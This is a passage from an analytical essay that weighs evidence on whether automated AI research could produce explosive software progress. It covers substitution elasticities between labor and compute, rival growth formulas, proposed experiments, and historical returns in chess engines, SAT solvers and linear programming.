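- **σ below 1:** β < 0, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that a human staff of constant size could produce an explosion without help from AI. Their estimate leaves an explosion possible if total compute is the right measure, but makes one very unlikely if the right measure is frontier experiments.

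Whitfill and Wu repeat both estimates with other samples and methods:

| Data or method | σ, total compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local pay levels used to isolate wage effects | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

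They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. Its standard error of 0.10 makes it compatible with values on both sides. Taken at face value, it implies that the pace of progress is capped, but at more than 300 times today's pace if compute and labor have equal weight.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of frontier experiments is the same in every observation, and they warn that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong.

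The same shortcut weakens an argument against the other specification. The argument is that if total compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should leave σ unchanged, and in fact σ changes drastically. But research compute in these data is training compute divided by three, so the regression has the same series on both sides, which could change σ even if total compute were the right measure.

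### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson argues that labs with abundant research labor could learn much more from a fixed amount of compute. They could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early, and get better at predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale were reliable enough, labs could run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. But as Whitfill and Wu point out, a constant advantage does not change the explosion condition. To change it, labs would have to keep learning to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments.

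Davidson also replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency halves that compute, it doubles the number of experiments as well as the amount of automated labor. Both inputs to F then double, so F doubles whatever the value of σ, and the explosion condition returns to r > 1.

This reply fails if experiments have to keep up with frontier models to be useful. Suppose a company uses a twofold efficiency gain to train a more capable model on the same chips. A test at the new frontier then takes as many chips as a test at the old one did, so the company can't run more tests. It could instead keep its models at the same level of ability and use the gain to run more tests, but it would then get more researchers rather than better ones.

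The reply also fails if efficiency gains only reduce the compute needed to run finished models, or if they reduce the compute needed for experiments too slowly. Suppose the number of experiments grows in proportion to efficiency raised to the power e, with e below 1. If σ is also below 1, the number of experiments eventually limits research, and growth keeps accelerating only if e is greater than 1/r. The same threshold applies to the rise of Trammell's parallelization ceiling.

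Davidson doubts that frontier experiments matter so much. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's total AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly, but algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero, because a shortage of experiments would then have slowed progress however many researchers joined the field. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.8, because the growing workforce could have made up for the lost experiments.

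Davidson also finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, because they could save compute in so many ways. With equal weights, that rules out elasticities below about 0.77. Davidson thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, and concludes that compute probably would not block an explosion in its early stages, while labor is 10 to 1,000 times its human level. Davidson bases the judgment about maximum speed on thinking through the possible savings and talking to AI researchers, not on measurements.

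Even within that range, compute could end the acceleration early. At a thousand times the labor, progress is 10 times faster with σ = 0.83 and 32 times faster with σ = 1. The effect on the feedback loop is even greater. Suppose compute is fixed and r, counting only labor, starts at 1.2. With σ = 1, r stays at 1.2, but with σ = 0.83, compute becomes a tighter constraint as labor grows, and r falls below 1 by the time labor has risen a little over fivefold. The loop has then stopped accelerating, although progress is still far below its cap of 32 times the starting pace.

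Taking compute bottlenecks into account, Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in less than a year.

### Tasks that only people can do

Unlimited compute would not help with research tasks that AI can't perform at all. Under Jones's law, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so the law can't account for this problem. Tadepalli points out that if the law held, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

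Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many kinds of task. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute produces on them. In this model, σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another, and Tadepalli assumes that it is below 1. If L is the human staff and u is the share of tasks that only people can do, research input can never exceed

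L u^(−1/(1−σ))

no matter how much compute runs the automated researchers. No one has estimated this σ for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from an economic model of automation. The ceiling is then about six times the human staff's output when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%. A thousandfold increase in research input is impossible until AI can do about 93% of the tasks. If σ were zero, it would have to do 99.9%.

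Efficiency gains alone therefore run into the tasks left to people. Capability gains alone fail for a different reason. When AI learns new tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, the same compute has to cover more kinds of work, and the number of automated researchers does not grow. Let A stand for the overall level of AI technology, and suppose that each 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks u by μ%. An explosion then requires both

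λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1−σ)β (capability)

Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives a measure of returns, and the lower of the two measures determines whether growth eventually accelerates. Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07, just above the threshold.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Among METR's tasks, longer ones account for a steadily falling share of total working time. If AI research follows the same pattern, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. With σ = 0.61, these figures give capability returns of 3.45, well above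 the threshold.

That figure depends on a pattern fitted to only 15 tasks, which take people between four and 18.5 hours, while some research projects take months. Fitting the pattern to all tasks longer than one hour lowers capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero has almost the same effect, and the two changes together lower returns to about 0.5.

Tadepalli tests such combinations with 200,000 simulated draws from the plausible ranges of six inputs:

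| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than the other five inputs combined. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do.

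The 49% figure is the share of draws that meet both conditions when the input ranges are chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and too dependent on past AI development to support a precise probability. The model counts only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves out compute for experiments, so a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even in draws that meet both conditions. The model could also understate the chance of an explosion, because it treats better-than-human research judgment only as a gain in efficiency.

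### Automation that outpaces the bottleneck

Acceleration can continue despite a bottleneck if the bottleneck shrinks fast enough. At Tadepalli's central values, the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink by about 28% a year to meet the capability condition. The calibration implies that software progress alone has been shrinking it by about 69% a year. The margin is large, but the pace has to continue through the last few percent of tasks, which may be the hardest to automate.

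Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion for the whole economy. They extend a Jones-style growth model to a network of sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. This result still holds with bottlenecks, as long as tasks are automated fast enough.

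In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors causes growth to reach a singularity within six years. Software does not have to sustain this growth alone, because progress elsewhere in the economy contributes. Companies could also build many chips in six years, so the simulation is only weak evidence about what happens when research labor grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays fixed.

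## Whether past data can tell the rival formulas apart

The arguments about ceilings, compute and waiting times lead to different formulas for how the speed of progress depends on research input. These formulas can give almost the same results near today's level of effort. They differ enough to matter for forecasts only when effort is many times higher.

### One starting point, four forecasts

In this comparison, today's research input and speed of progress both equal 1. Software efficiency stays constant for now, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas plays no part. In all four formulas, 1% more research at today's input speeds up progress by 0.5%. The power law is Jones's law with λ = 0.5. The fixed-compute formula gives labor and compute equal weight and sets ρ to −0.4, which makes the elasticity of substitution about 0.71. The logarithmic formula is the one in *Preparing for the Intelligence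 Explosion*, adjusted to the same starting response. The last formula follows the power law until input has risen tenfold, after which more researchers add nothing.

| Formula | Speed at input R | R = 2 | R = 8 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | R^0.5 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 10.0 | 31.6 |
| Fixed compute | [0.5 + 0.5R^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) | 1.38 | 2.29 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Logarithmic | 1 + 0.5 ln R | 1.35 | 2.04 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
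| Ceiling at tenfold input | min(R, 10)^0.5 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

When input doubles, the highest and lowest forecasts are only 5% apart. The power law and the ceiling formula give identical forecasts for growth in input up to tenfold. At thousandfold growth, the power law gives a speed six to ten times that of the other formulas.

The fixed-compute and logarithmic formulas are hard to tell apart because they differ by no more than 20% at any level of input in the table. They cross when input is between 4,000 and 5,000 times today's. But the fixed-compute formula describes a shortage of chips, while the logarithmic formula describes a shortage of work that researchers can do in parallel. Buying more chips would remove only the first obstacle.

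### Feeding progress back into research

Now let automated researchers do all the work on fixed hardware, so that research input rises in proportion to software efficiency (R = A). Progress also gets harder as efficiency rises. If s(R) is the speed in the table above, then

growth rate of A = g₀ s(A) A^(−β)

where g₀ is the starting growth rate. With β = 0.4, every formula starts with returns of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, which is comfortably inside the published range. The table below shows the growth rate relative to its starting value. For the last column, efficiency takes four and a half months to double at the starting rate.

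| Formula | A = 2 | A = 8 | A = 100 | A = 1,000 | Time to A = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 32 months |
| Fixed compute | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 68 months |
| Logarithmic | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 77 months |
| Ceiling at tenfold input | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 82 months |

If efficiency kept growing at its starting rate, a thousandfold gain would take 45 months. Only the power law reaches that gain sooner. Growth speeds up at first under all four formulas, but the growth rate peaks at 2% above its starting level under the logarithmic formula and 5% above it under the fixed-compute formula, in both cases before efficiency has tripled. Under the ceiling formula, the growth rate rises by 26%, then falls back to its starting level by the time efficiency has risen 18-fold.

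A smaller β postpones the slowdown but does not prevent it. With β = 0.1, returns start at 5, far above most estimates. Growth then peaks after a 240-fold gain in efficiency under the fixed-compute formula and after a 3,000-fold gain under the logarithmic one. Since software may reach its own limits before then, a low enough β would make the choice of formula matter much less.

If the loop begins with a sudden thousandfold jump in research labor, the formulas give different results from the first day. Under the power law, 1% more research speeds up progress by 0.5%, as it did before the jump. The figure drops to 0.11% under the logarithmic formula, 0.06% under the fixed-compute formula and zero above the ceiling. With β = 0.4, progress is faster than before the jump under all four formulas, but it keeps accelerating only under the power law.

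These calculations hold the ceiling and the compute needed for each experiment constant. Better coordination tools, or experiments that need less compute, would raise the three lower forecasts, but records of labor and efficiency don't show by how much.

### How much noise would hide the difference

Suppose researchers could measure the speed of progress today and again after input had risen eightfold, and could correct perfectly for the growing difficulty of ideas. For the second measurement, the power law predicts a speed 23% higher than the fixed-compute formula does and 39% higher than the logarithmic one does. To detect these gaps at the usual threshold of two standard errors, researchers would have to measure each speed with a standard error of at most about 7% to distinguish the power law from the fixed-compute formula, and about 12% to distinguish it from the logarithmic one.

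Actual measurements are much noisier. The estimates of efficiency growth that Tadepalli combines have an average standard deviation of 0.40 in logarithms, so a typical error is a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. With independent errors of that size, it would take about 12 measurements at each level of input to tell the power law from the logarithmic formula, and about 29 to tell it from the fixed-compute formula. These numbers are rough, because an error that affected both levels equally would cancel, making the task easier, while the pace over one year is harder to measure than an average over a decade.

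The comparison is also too generous because it assumes that researchers already know the starting response, which they have to estimate from the same data. If the true formula were logarithmic, a power law with an exponent of 0.34 instead of 0.5 would match the speeds at both ends of the eightfold range and be wrong by only about 6% in the middle. Detecting that difference would require errors of 2.5% or less or, with the present noise, about 250 measurements at each of three levels of input. Yet if input grew a thousandfold, the same power law would predict a speed of 10.7 when the true speed would be 4.5.

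Ord suggests checking whether the response changes, as well as measuring its average. In this example, if the logarithmic formula were right, 1% more research would speed up progress by 0.25% after an eightfold increase, down from 0.5% originally. Measuring that drop would be informative, but it would require researchers to detect the same slight curve. Ord also warns that small differences near the border between growth patterns can have very large effects later, while measurements of AI ability are rough.

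A much larger increase in research effort would make the formulas easy to tell apart. At a thousandfold increase, the predictions of the power law and the logarithmic formula differ sevenfold, and a single measurement at each end would usually reveal a difference of more than about threefold. But forecasters would get this evidence only after the jump they want to predict.

### Why a long record is not enough

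Research input has grown a great deal in some fields, but over many years. In computer vision, the number of authors grew about 600-fold in a decade. If r is constant, the totals for authors and efficiency give an r of about 1.45.

The logarithmic formula can reproduce the same totals. If the 2012 level of input is set to 1, the starting response is still 0.5, and efficiency grew at the same rate at the end of the decade as at the beginning, then β must be about 0.16. Efficiency would have grown about a quarter faster in the middle of the decade than at either end, but a single ten-year average cannot show this. By the end, the effective λ would have fallen to 0.12. Dividing that by β gives returns of about 0.77, so an automated loop starting at that point would slow down.

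The two totals therefore support opposite forecasts, depending on the formula. Any starting response above about 0.2, including the 0.5 used here, leaves returns below 1 at the end of the decade. A precise yearly record might rule out the extra growth in the middle of the decade, but researchers have only the ten-year average.

Compute creates a separate problem because it usually grew along with staff. If both rise eightfold, research input rises eightfold under the fixed-compute formula, just as it would if labor and compute could easily substitute for each other. The formula produces a bottleneck only when one input outgrows the other.

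The gap between labor growth and compute growth has been too small for past data to reveal much about which formula is right. At OpenAI's growth rates for staff and compute (2.3-fold and 3.7-fold a year), an equal-weight Cobb–Douglas formula gives a 25-fold increase in research input over three years. The formula with ρ = −0.4 gives a 23-fold increase, only 9% less. But if labor alone rises a thousandfold, research input rises 31.6-fold under Cobb–Douglas and 4.9-fold under the formula with ρ = −0.4.

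More flexible formulas also need more data, because a ceiling or a variable elasticity adds another parameter to estimate. Researchers can always fit the extra parameter if they make enough other assumptions, but a good fit is then weak evidence for the formula.

Even detecting that research input matters can be difficult. *Estimating Idea Production* treats this as a basic requirement for any measure of input and reports that many measures fail it. The best record in the survey, for the chess program Stockfish, passes. The paper fitted two models to the first 80% of the data, one in which effort affects progress and one in which it does not, and compared how well each predicted the rest. The likelihood was about 16 times as high under the model with effort. This is useful but limited evidence that effort has any effect, and it is harder to determine how that effect changes at high effort.

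### What published intervals leave out

A published interval for r usually gives the values that are compatible with the data if Jones's law is correct. It reflects uncertainty about the parameter but leaves out uncertainty about the formula, which more data of the same kind may not reduce. With enough measurements between one and eight times today's input, the interval for a power law's exponent could become very narrow even if the power law failed at twenty times today's input.

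Even a wide interval for the power law's exponent can exclude what the other formulas predict. If the exponent could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the power law predicts a speed-up between 8-fold and 126-fold when research effort grows a thousandfold. The other three formulas predict speed-ups of 3-fold to 5-fold, all below that range.

Whitfill and Wu estimate how easily labor replaces compute under two definitions of compute. Their standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 1.9 to 3.2 when total compute is the input and −0.5 to 0.3 when frontier experiments are. The intervals do not overlap because each accounts for sampling error under its own definition but not for the possibility that the other definition is right. The average of the two estimates, about 1.2, lies outside both intervals.

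Simulations can have the same limitation even when they vary many inputs. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, and that learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. These are shares of the uncertainty within one model, so they don't include the chance that the model omits something important.

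Adding compute for experiments, which the model leaves out, could change the result drastically. Efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56% of the simulated draws. Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for fixed compute divides returns by three, so they would have to exceed 3 before the adjustment. The top of Tadepalli's 95% interval is 2.52, so fewer than 2.5% of draws would exceed 3. Because the size of the adjustment is disputed, this doesn't show that an explosion is that unlikely, but it does show that one change to the formula can have a larger effect than all the variation inside the simulation.

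Forecasters could instead give each formula a probability and combine the results. With equal probabilities, the four formulas in the first table give an average speed-up of 11 when research effort grows a thousandfold. None of them gives a figure close to 11 on its own, so the full set of forecasts is more informative than the average. The probabilities would have to come mostly from judgments about how research works, since the historical data do little to favor one formula over another.

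### Experiments that vary labor and compute separately

Experiments could avoid many of these problems because researchers would choose the inputs instead of waiting for them to change. Researchers could also make labor and compute differ much more than companies normally allow. The table below shows what each formula predicts when labor, compute or both rise eightfold. It includes two versions of the power law, which make the same prediction when only labor changes.

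| Formula | 8 times the labor | 8 times the compute | 8 times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, labor only | 2.83 | 1.00 | 2.83 |
| Power law with labor and compute (Cobb–Douglas) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8.00 |
| Labor and compute with ρ = −0.4 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 8.00 |
| Logarithmic | 2.04 | 1.00 | 2.04 |

The logarithmic row assumes that researchers have all the compute they can use and are limited only by the difficulty of dividing up the work. When both inputs are raised, it gives a speed of 2.04, while the fixed-compute formula (ρ = −0.4) gives 8. Adding labor alone would leave the two only 12% apart. Real research probably faces both obstacles, so the result would fall between the two.

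Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning different compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much software innovation each group produces. Random assignment matters because companies normally give more compute to promising projects, which makes compute look more useful than it is. This test would mainly distinguish Cobb–Douglas from the fixed-compute formula with ρ = −0.4.

The experimenters could cut compute a thousandfold instead of hiring a thousand times as many people, since both changes create the same imbalance under either formula. Cobb–Douglas predicts that researchers would then work at about 3% of their original speed, while the other formula predicts about 0.5%, the same 6.5-fold gap as in the thousandfold column of the first table. The test would not reveal problems with coordinating a larger workforce, since the number of researchers stays the same. A tiny compute budget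 might also rule out whole types of experiment, so the experimenters would have to try several budgets and check whether speed declined smoothly.

Ho and Whitfill also propose taking algorithms that work in small training runs and testing them in progressively larger ones. Frequent failures at larger scales would strengthen the case for the fixed-compute formula over the power law, and consistent success would weaken it. The most relevant test, at frontier scale, is also the most expensive. It requires enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.

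Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that change training data and algorithms separately, to measure how much past progress came from better data. They would consider an explosion less likely if most of it did. These experiments would improve the measurement of software progress, but they would not distinguish between the four formulas, which differ only in how progress responds to effort.

### Growing teams on a fixed task

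Trammell proposes an experiment in which ever larger teams of AI agents work on the same problem. The results would distinguish the power law from the logarithmic and ceiling formulas. The agents could, for example, try to improve the training efficiency of NanoGPT, a small language model that takes little compute to train repeatedly.

Compute per agent should stay the same as the teams grow. If a thousand agents had to share the compute originally given to one, the fixed-compute formula would predict almost the same speed-up as the logarithmic one (4.9 compared with 4.5). Diminishing returns could then appear in the experiment without it being clear whether coordination or a shortage of compute caused them. Running the test both with constant compute per agent and with constant total compute would help identify the cause.

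Because Trammell's teams all have the same deadline, a large team will get further and face harder problems, so its total gain reflects both λ and β. Timing how long each team takes to reach the same target would avoid this. If the number of agents is constant, the time needed to raise efficiency from A₀ to A* is

t = (A*^β − A₀^β) / [βδ s(R)]

Every team covers the same distance, so everything except s(R) cancels when researchers compare the teams' times. Researchers can therefore learn how speed depends on team size without first estimating β. They could also use the records from Trammell's fixed-period design by noting when each team passed several intermediate targets.

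Suppose one agent takes 100 hours to reach the target. With compute per agent held constant, the formulas predict these times for larger teams:

| Number of agents | Power law | Logarithmic | Ceiling at 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 10 | 32 hours | 46 hours | 32 hours |
| 100 | 10 hours | 30 hours | 32 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 22 hours | 32 hours |

A hundred agents would be enough to show a threefold difference between the power law and the other two formulas. Distinguishing the logarithmic formula from the ceiling formula would take larger teams or many repetitions, because they differ by only about 40% even with a thousand agents. The differences between real teams might also be smoother than either formula predicts.

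The result would apply most directly to the chosen task and tools. Training NanoGPT takes far less time than training a frontier model, so agents could complete many rounds of experiments in a few days, whereas a company might complete only a few large training runs in a year. A team that showed no ceiling on the small task might therefore still hit one at the frontier. The small task could also show a lower ceiling than AI research as a whole, because a narrow task may offer fewer useful directions to explore. Repeating the test on larger models and broader problems would show whether the ceiling rises or falls.

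## Long-run returns in computer chess, SAT solving and linear programming

Until someone runs such experiments, the longest records of software progress come from older fields, such as computer chess and mathematical solvers. Researchers can measure progress in these fields quite cleanly by running old and new versions of a program on the same computer, so any difference in speed comes from the software. To measure hardware progress, they run the same program on an old computer and a new one.

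The records from these fields can show whether progress stayed steady over decades and how much an estimate of r depends on how people measure it. Research effort grew far less than a thousandfold, so the records don't cover growth on that scale.

### Eleven years of Stockfish

The best data are on Stockfish, an open-source chess program that *Estimating Idea Production* follows from 2013 to 2024. Output is the compute saved at a fixed level of play, inferred from Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. A gain of ΔE points multiplies efficiency by exp(ΔE/143), so about 99 points count as one doubling. Input is the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where contributors test changes to the program.

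The best fit has λ = 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and β = 0.48 (standard error 0.07), which gives an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). If testing had no effect, including it would improve the fit this much by chance about 0.4% of the time.

Testing grew by 23% a year and Stockfish's efficiency by 55%, a naive ratio of 2.4. At an r of 0.83, however, 23% growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. The fit therefore implies that Stockfish has been improving much faster than it can sustain, which explains why the naive ratio is so much higher than r.

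If the exponents held, a thousandfold increase in testing would make progress 15 times as fast at first and eventually raise efficiency about 300-fold. But testing grew only about tenfold over the record. At tenfold effort, a logarithmic formula with the same starting response predicts a speed-up of 1.9, compared with 2.5 under Jones's law. At thousandfold effort, the logarithmic formula predicts 3.7 and Jones's law predicts 15.

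The estimate is also sensitive to how many rating points a doubling of compute adds. In the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a commenter who had benchmarked chess programs reported that doubling compute adds about 300 points when a program has very little compute, but only about 30 points some ten doublings later. In the range where programs usually run, the figure is about 70. Using 70 points instead of 99 turns the same rating gains into 1.4 times as many doublings of efficiency and raises r from 0.83 to 1.17. The published standard error excludes uncertainty in this figure, which is large enough to move r across the threshold.

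Contributors may also run more tests when they have promising ideas or when progress stalls. To correct for this influence of progress on effort, Erdil and colleagues would need something that changed the amount of testing without otherwise affecting chess progress, but they could not find a convincing example.

Finally, each test is an experiment run on a computer, so the Stockfish estimate measures the returns to running more experiments rather than to adding labor while compute stays fixed.

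### The neural-network jump of 2020

In 2020, Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network, and its efficiency jumped. Under Jones's law, such a jump makes every further gain harder. If the network doubled efficiency, a β of 0.48 implies that efficiency would afterward grow about 28% more slowly with the same amount of testing. But a breakthrough can also make new, easy improvements possible, in which case growth would hold steady or speed up.

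Researchers could check whether the breakthrough reset returns by estimating the exponents separately for the years before and after 2020. Erdil and colleagues instead fit one pair of exponents to the whole record and treat the jump as an unusually large random shock, so their result doesn't show whether it did. Their simulations seldom produce a jump that large, even though the model allows for jumps. When they tested the model's predictions, they also made sure that the data used for fitting included the jump. Otherwise the model would have been fitted only to small shocks, and the test would mainly have measured how far the jump fell outside its predictions.

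A forecaster with only the data up to 2019 would have had the same problem. The neural network also drew on years of deep learning research that Fishtest does not count, so testing probably looks more productive than it was.

### Gains that need a bigger computer

Some software improvements help only when a program has plenty of compute. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes measuring these improvements with two matches between an old program and a new one. Researchers would use an old computer to find how little compute the new program needs to beat the old program, and a new computer to find how much compute the old program needs to beat the new program.

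Suppose the new program needs only 1% of the old computer's power to match what the old program does on that computer, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's power to match what the new program does there. Software has then improved 100-fold for the old computer and 10,000-fold for the new one. The difference comes from adapting software to bigger machines. Davidson and Houlden cut their r for AI from 3 to 1.7 to account for the loss of this source of progress.

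A commenter had already run part of the chess experiment and found that a neural-network program gained slightly more than traditional programs from extra compute and lost more when compute was scarce. This suggests that some of the recent gains in chess would have been smaller on old computers, but it doesn't show how much smaller.

A fuller version of the experiment exists for SAT solving. SAT solvers decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers use them to check hardware and software designs for errors. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran two generations of solvers on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. They gave each solver 200 problems and 15 minutes per problem.

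| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Both groups solved 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Twenty years of software progress therefore helped about as much as twenty years of hardware progress.

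Hardware and software progress also depended heavily on each other. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved 119 more problems than Grasp on the new computer but only four more on the old one. Of the three modern solvers, it was the best on the new machine and the worst on the old. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. Glucose did much better than MapleSat19 on the old machine, so not all of the progress required new hardware. Still, results from either computer alone would be misleading.

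The exact counts are unreliable because the experimenters did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) found that zChaff had declared an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable within a tenth of a second, and that Grasp had made the same mistake. They also found other contradictions in the results, and concluded that correcting them makes software progress look considerably larger.

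### What the SAT record says about r

The challenge counted solved problems rather than measuring speed, so efficiency growth has to be inferred. *Estimating Idea Production* combines the finding that software mattered at least as much as hardware with Moore's law, under which hardware performance doubles every two years. This implies 10.5 doublings of software efficiency between 1997 and 2018. The number of people publishing on SAT grew nearly sixfold, or about 2.5 doublings, so the ratio of efficiency doublings to researcher doublings is 4.2. The Bayesian estimate of this ratio has a median of 3.5 and a 90% interval from 1.3 to 6.9.

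This is the survey's highest estimate of r, and it may be much too high, because newer hardware did not speed up solvers as much as Moore's law suggests. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) found that the same optimization software ran about 20 times faster, or 4.3 doublings, on a modern computer than on one from about 2001. If hardware helped SAT solvers by a similar amount and software progress only matched it, the ratio falls from 4.2 to 1.7. The corrections by Biere and colleagues would raise the ratio, since they increase software's share.

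Competition records give a better idea of the timing. Biere and colleagues ran most of the competition winners from 2002 to 2022, along with two important older solvers, on identical computers. The 2,000 test problems came from six competitions spanning two decades. Newer solvers consistently solved more of them, but most years brought only slight improvement. Larger jumps came every three to five years, including one around 2005 and 2006, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching for an answer.

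The researchers acknowledge that they had an interest in this result because they build solvers and organize the competitions. Developers also tune solvers on past competition problems. But newer solvers did better even on problems from 2022, which none of the developers had seen when they built their solvers.

An even larger jump came around 2000. Solvers had begun to record the combination of choices that caused each contradiction, so that they would not repeat it. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023), this and faster ways of choosing the next variable let them solve some industrial problems up to a hundred times as fast as any other approach. A ten-year average that included this jump would be very different from one that began just after it.

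None of these histories records how many people worked on solvers each year or how much time they spent. Without that data, r cannot be computed for the separate periods, and the jumps could reflect either higher returns after a breakthrough or more work by researchers.

### Linear and integer programming

A linear program finds the cheapest or most profitable plan when costs and constraints are simple sums. A classic example is finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. Integer programs also require some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline schedules, and are usually much harder to solve.

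*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes how an early diet problem with 77 variables took 120 person-days to solve by hand. Linear programming software continued to improve greatly after the early 1980s, when specialists thought that it had matured and that only faster computers would bring large gains. In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar published a new method that had strong theoretical guarantees and looked promising in practice. It led to a new family of algorithms and revived interest in improving the existing family. Between 1988 and 2004, software improvements made the CPLEX solver about 3,300 times as fast, while computers became about 1,600 times as fast.

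Koch and colleagues later compared the best solver for each problem around 2001 with the best in 2020, and summarized several earlier studies. The table adds the doubling times these speed-ups imply.

| Software and period | Speed-up from software | Doubling time | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, CPLEX, 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 16 months | none |
| Linear, CPLEX, 1997–2001 | 2.3 | 3.3 years | none |
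| Linear, best solvers, 2001–2020 | 9 | 6.3 years | paper authors, up about 4-fold |
| Integer, CPLEX, 1997–2002 | 12 | 17 months | none |
| Integer, CPLEX, 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 4.5 years | none |
| Integer, best solvers, 2001–2020 | 50 | 3.5 years | none |

Progress in linear programming slowed a great deal. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 1.5 for the last two decades by dividing output growth by growth in the number of authors. Their Bayesian estimate has a median of 1.1 and a 90% interval from 0.2 to 3.1. No one recorded research effort for 1988 to 2004, so r cannot be computed for that period. If the number of authors had grown at its later rate, the same division would give about 7.

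That looks like a large fall in returns, but Jones's law can also produce a slowdown with constant exponents. If Karmarkar's discovery drew many researchers into the field within a few years, and their number then grew slowly, progress would have sped up and then gradually slowed. Steady growth in effort fits the record less well. To keep the ratio at 1.5 in both periods, the number of authors would have had to grow more than 200-fold in the first 16 years. The record therefore suggests falling returns, a one-time surge of effort, or both.

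In integer programming, even the size of the software gain is in dispute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that software speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years on a benchmark of 1,892 problems, a trend it calls surprisingly consistent. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) gives a similar total, a 580,000-fold gain between 1991 and 2013. But one study summarized by Koch and colleagues found only a 68-fold gain between 1991 and 2007. The years from 2007 to 2013 can't explain the gap, since CPLEX gained less than fivefold in the whole decade to 2012.

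Time limits probably explain much of the gap between the 580,000-fold and 68-fold figures. The 1991 solver could finish only 15% of the problems in that study within the limit of about eight hours. Researchers usually count an unfinished problem as taking exactly the time limit, which hides most of the gain on the hardest problems. The larger figure implies 2.3 times as many doublings per year as the smaller one, so any estimate of r for those years would also differ by a factor of 2.3.

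The apparently steady trend also contains a large jump. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a new version of a commercial solver that ran almost ten times as fast as the previous one, a gain equal to about three and a half years of progress at the 13-month rate. Its developers had added cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. A chart of the speed-ups labels this jump as mining a backlog of theory. Mathematicians had done much of the underlying work earlier, so a count of the people working on solvers at the time would leave out that effort.

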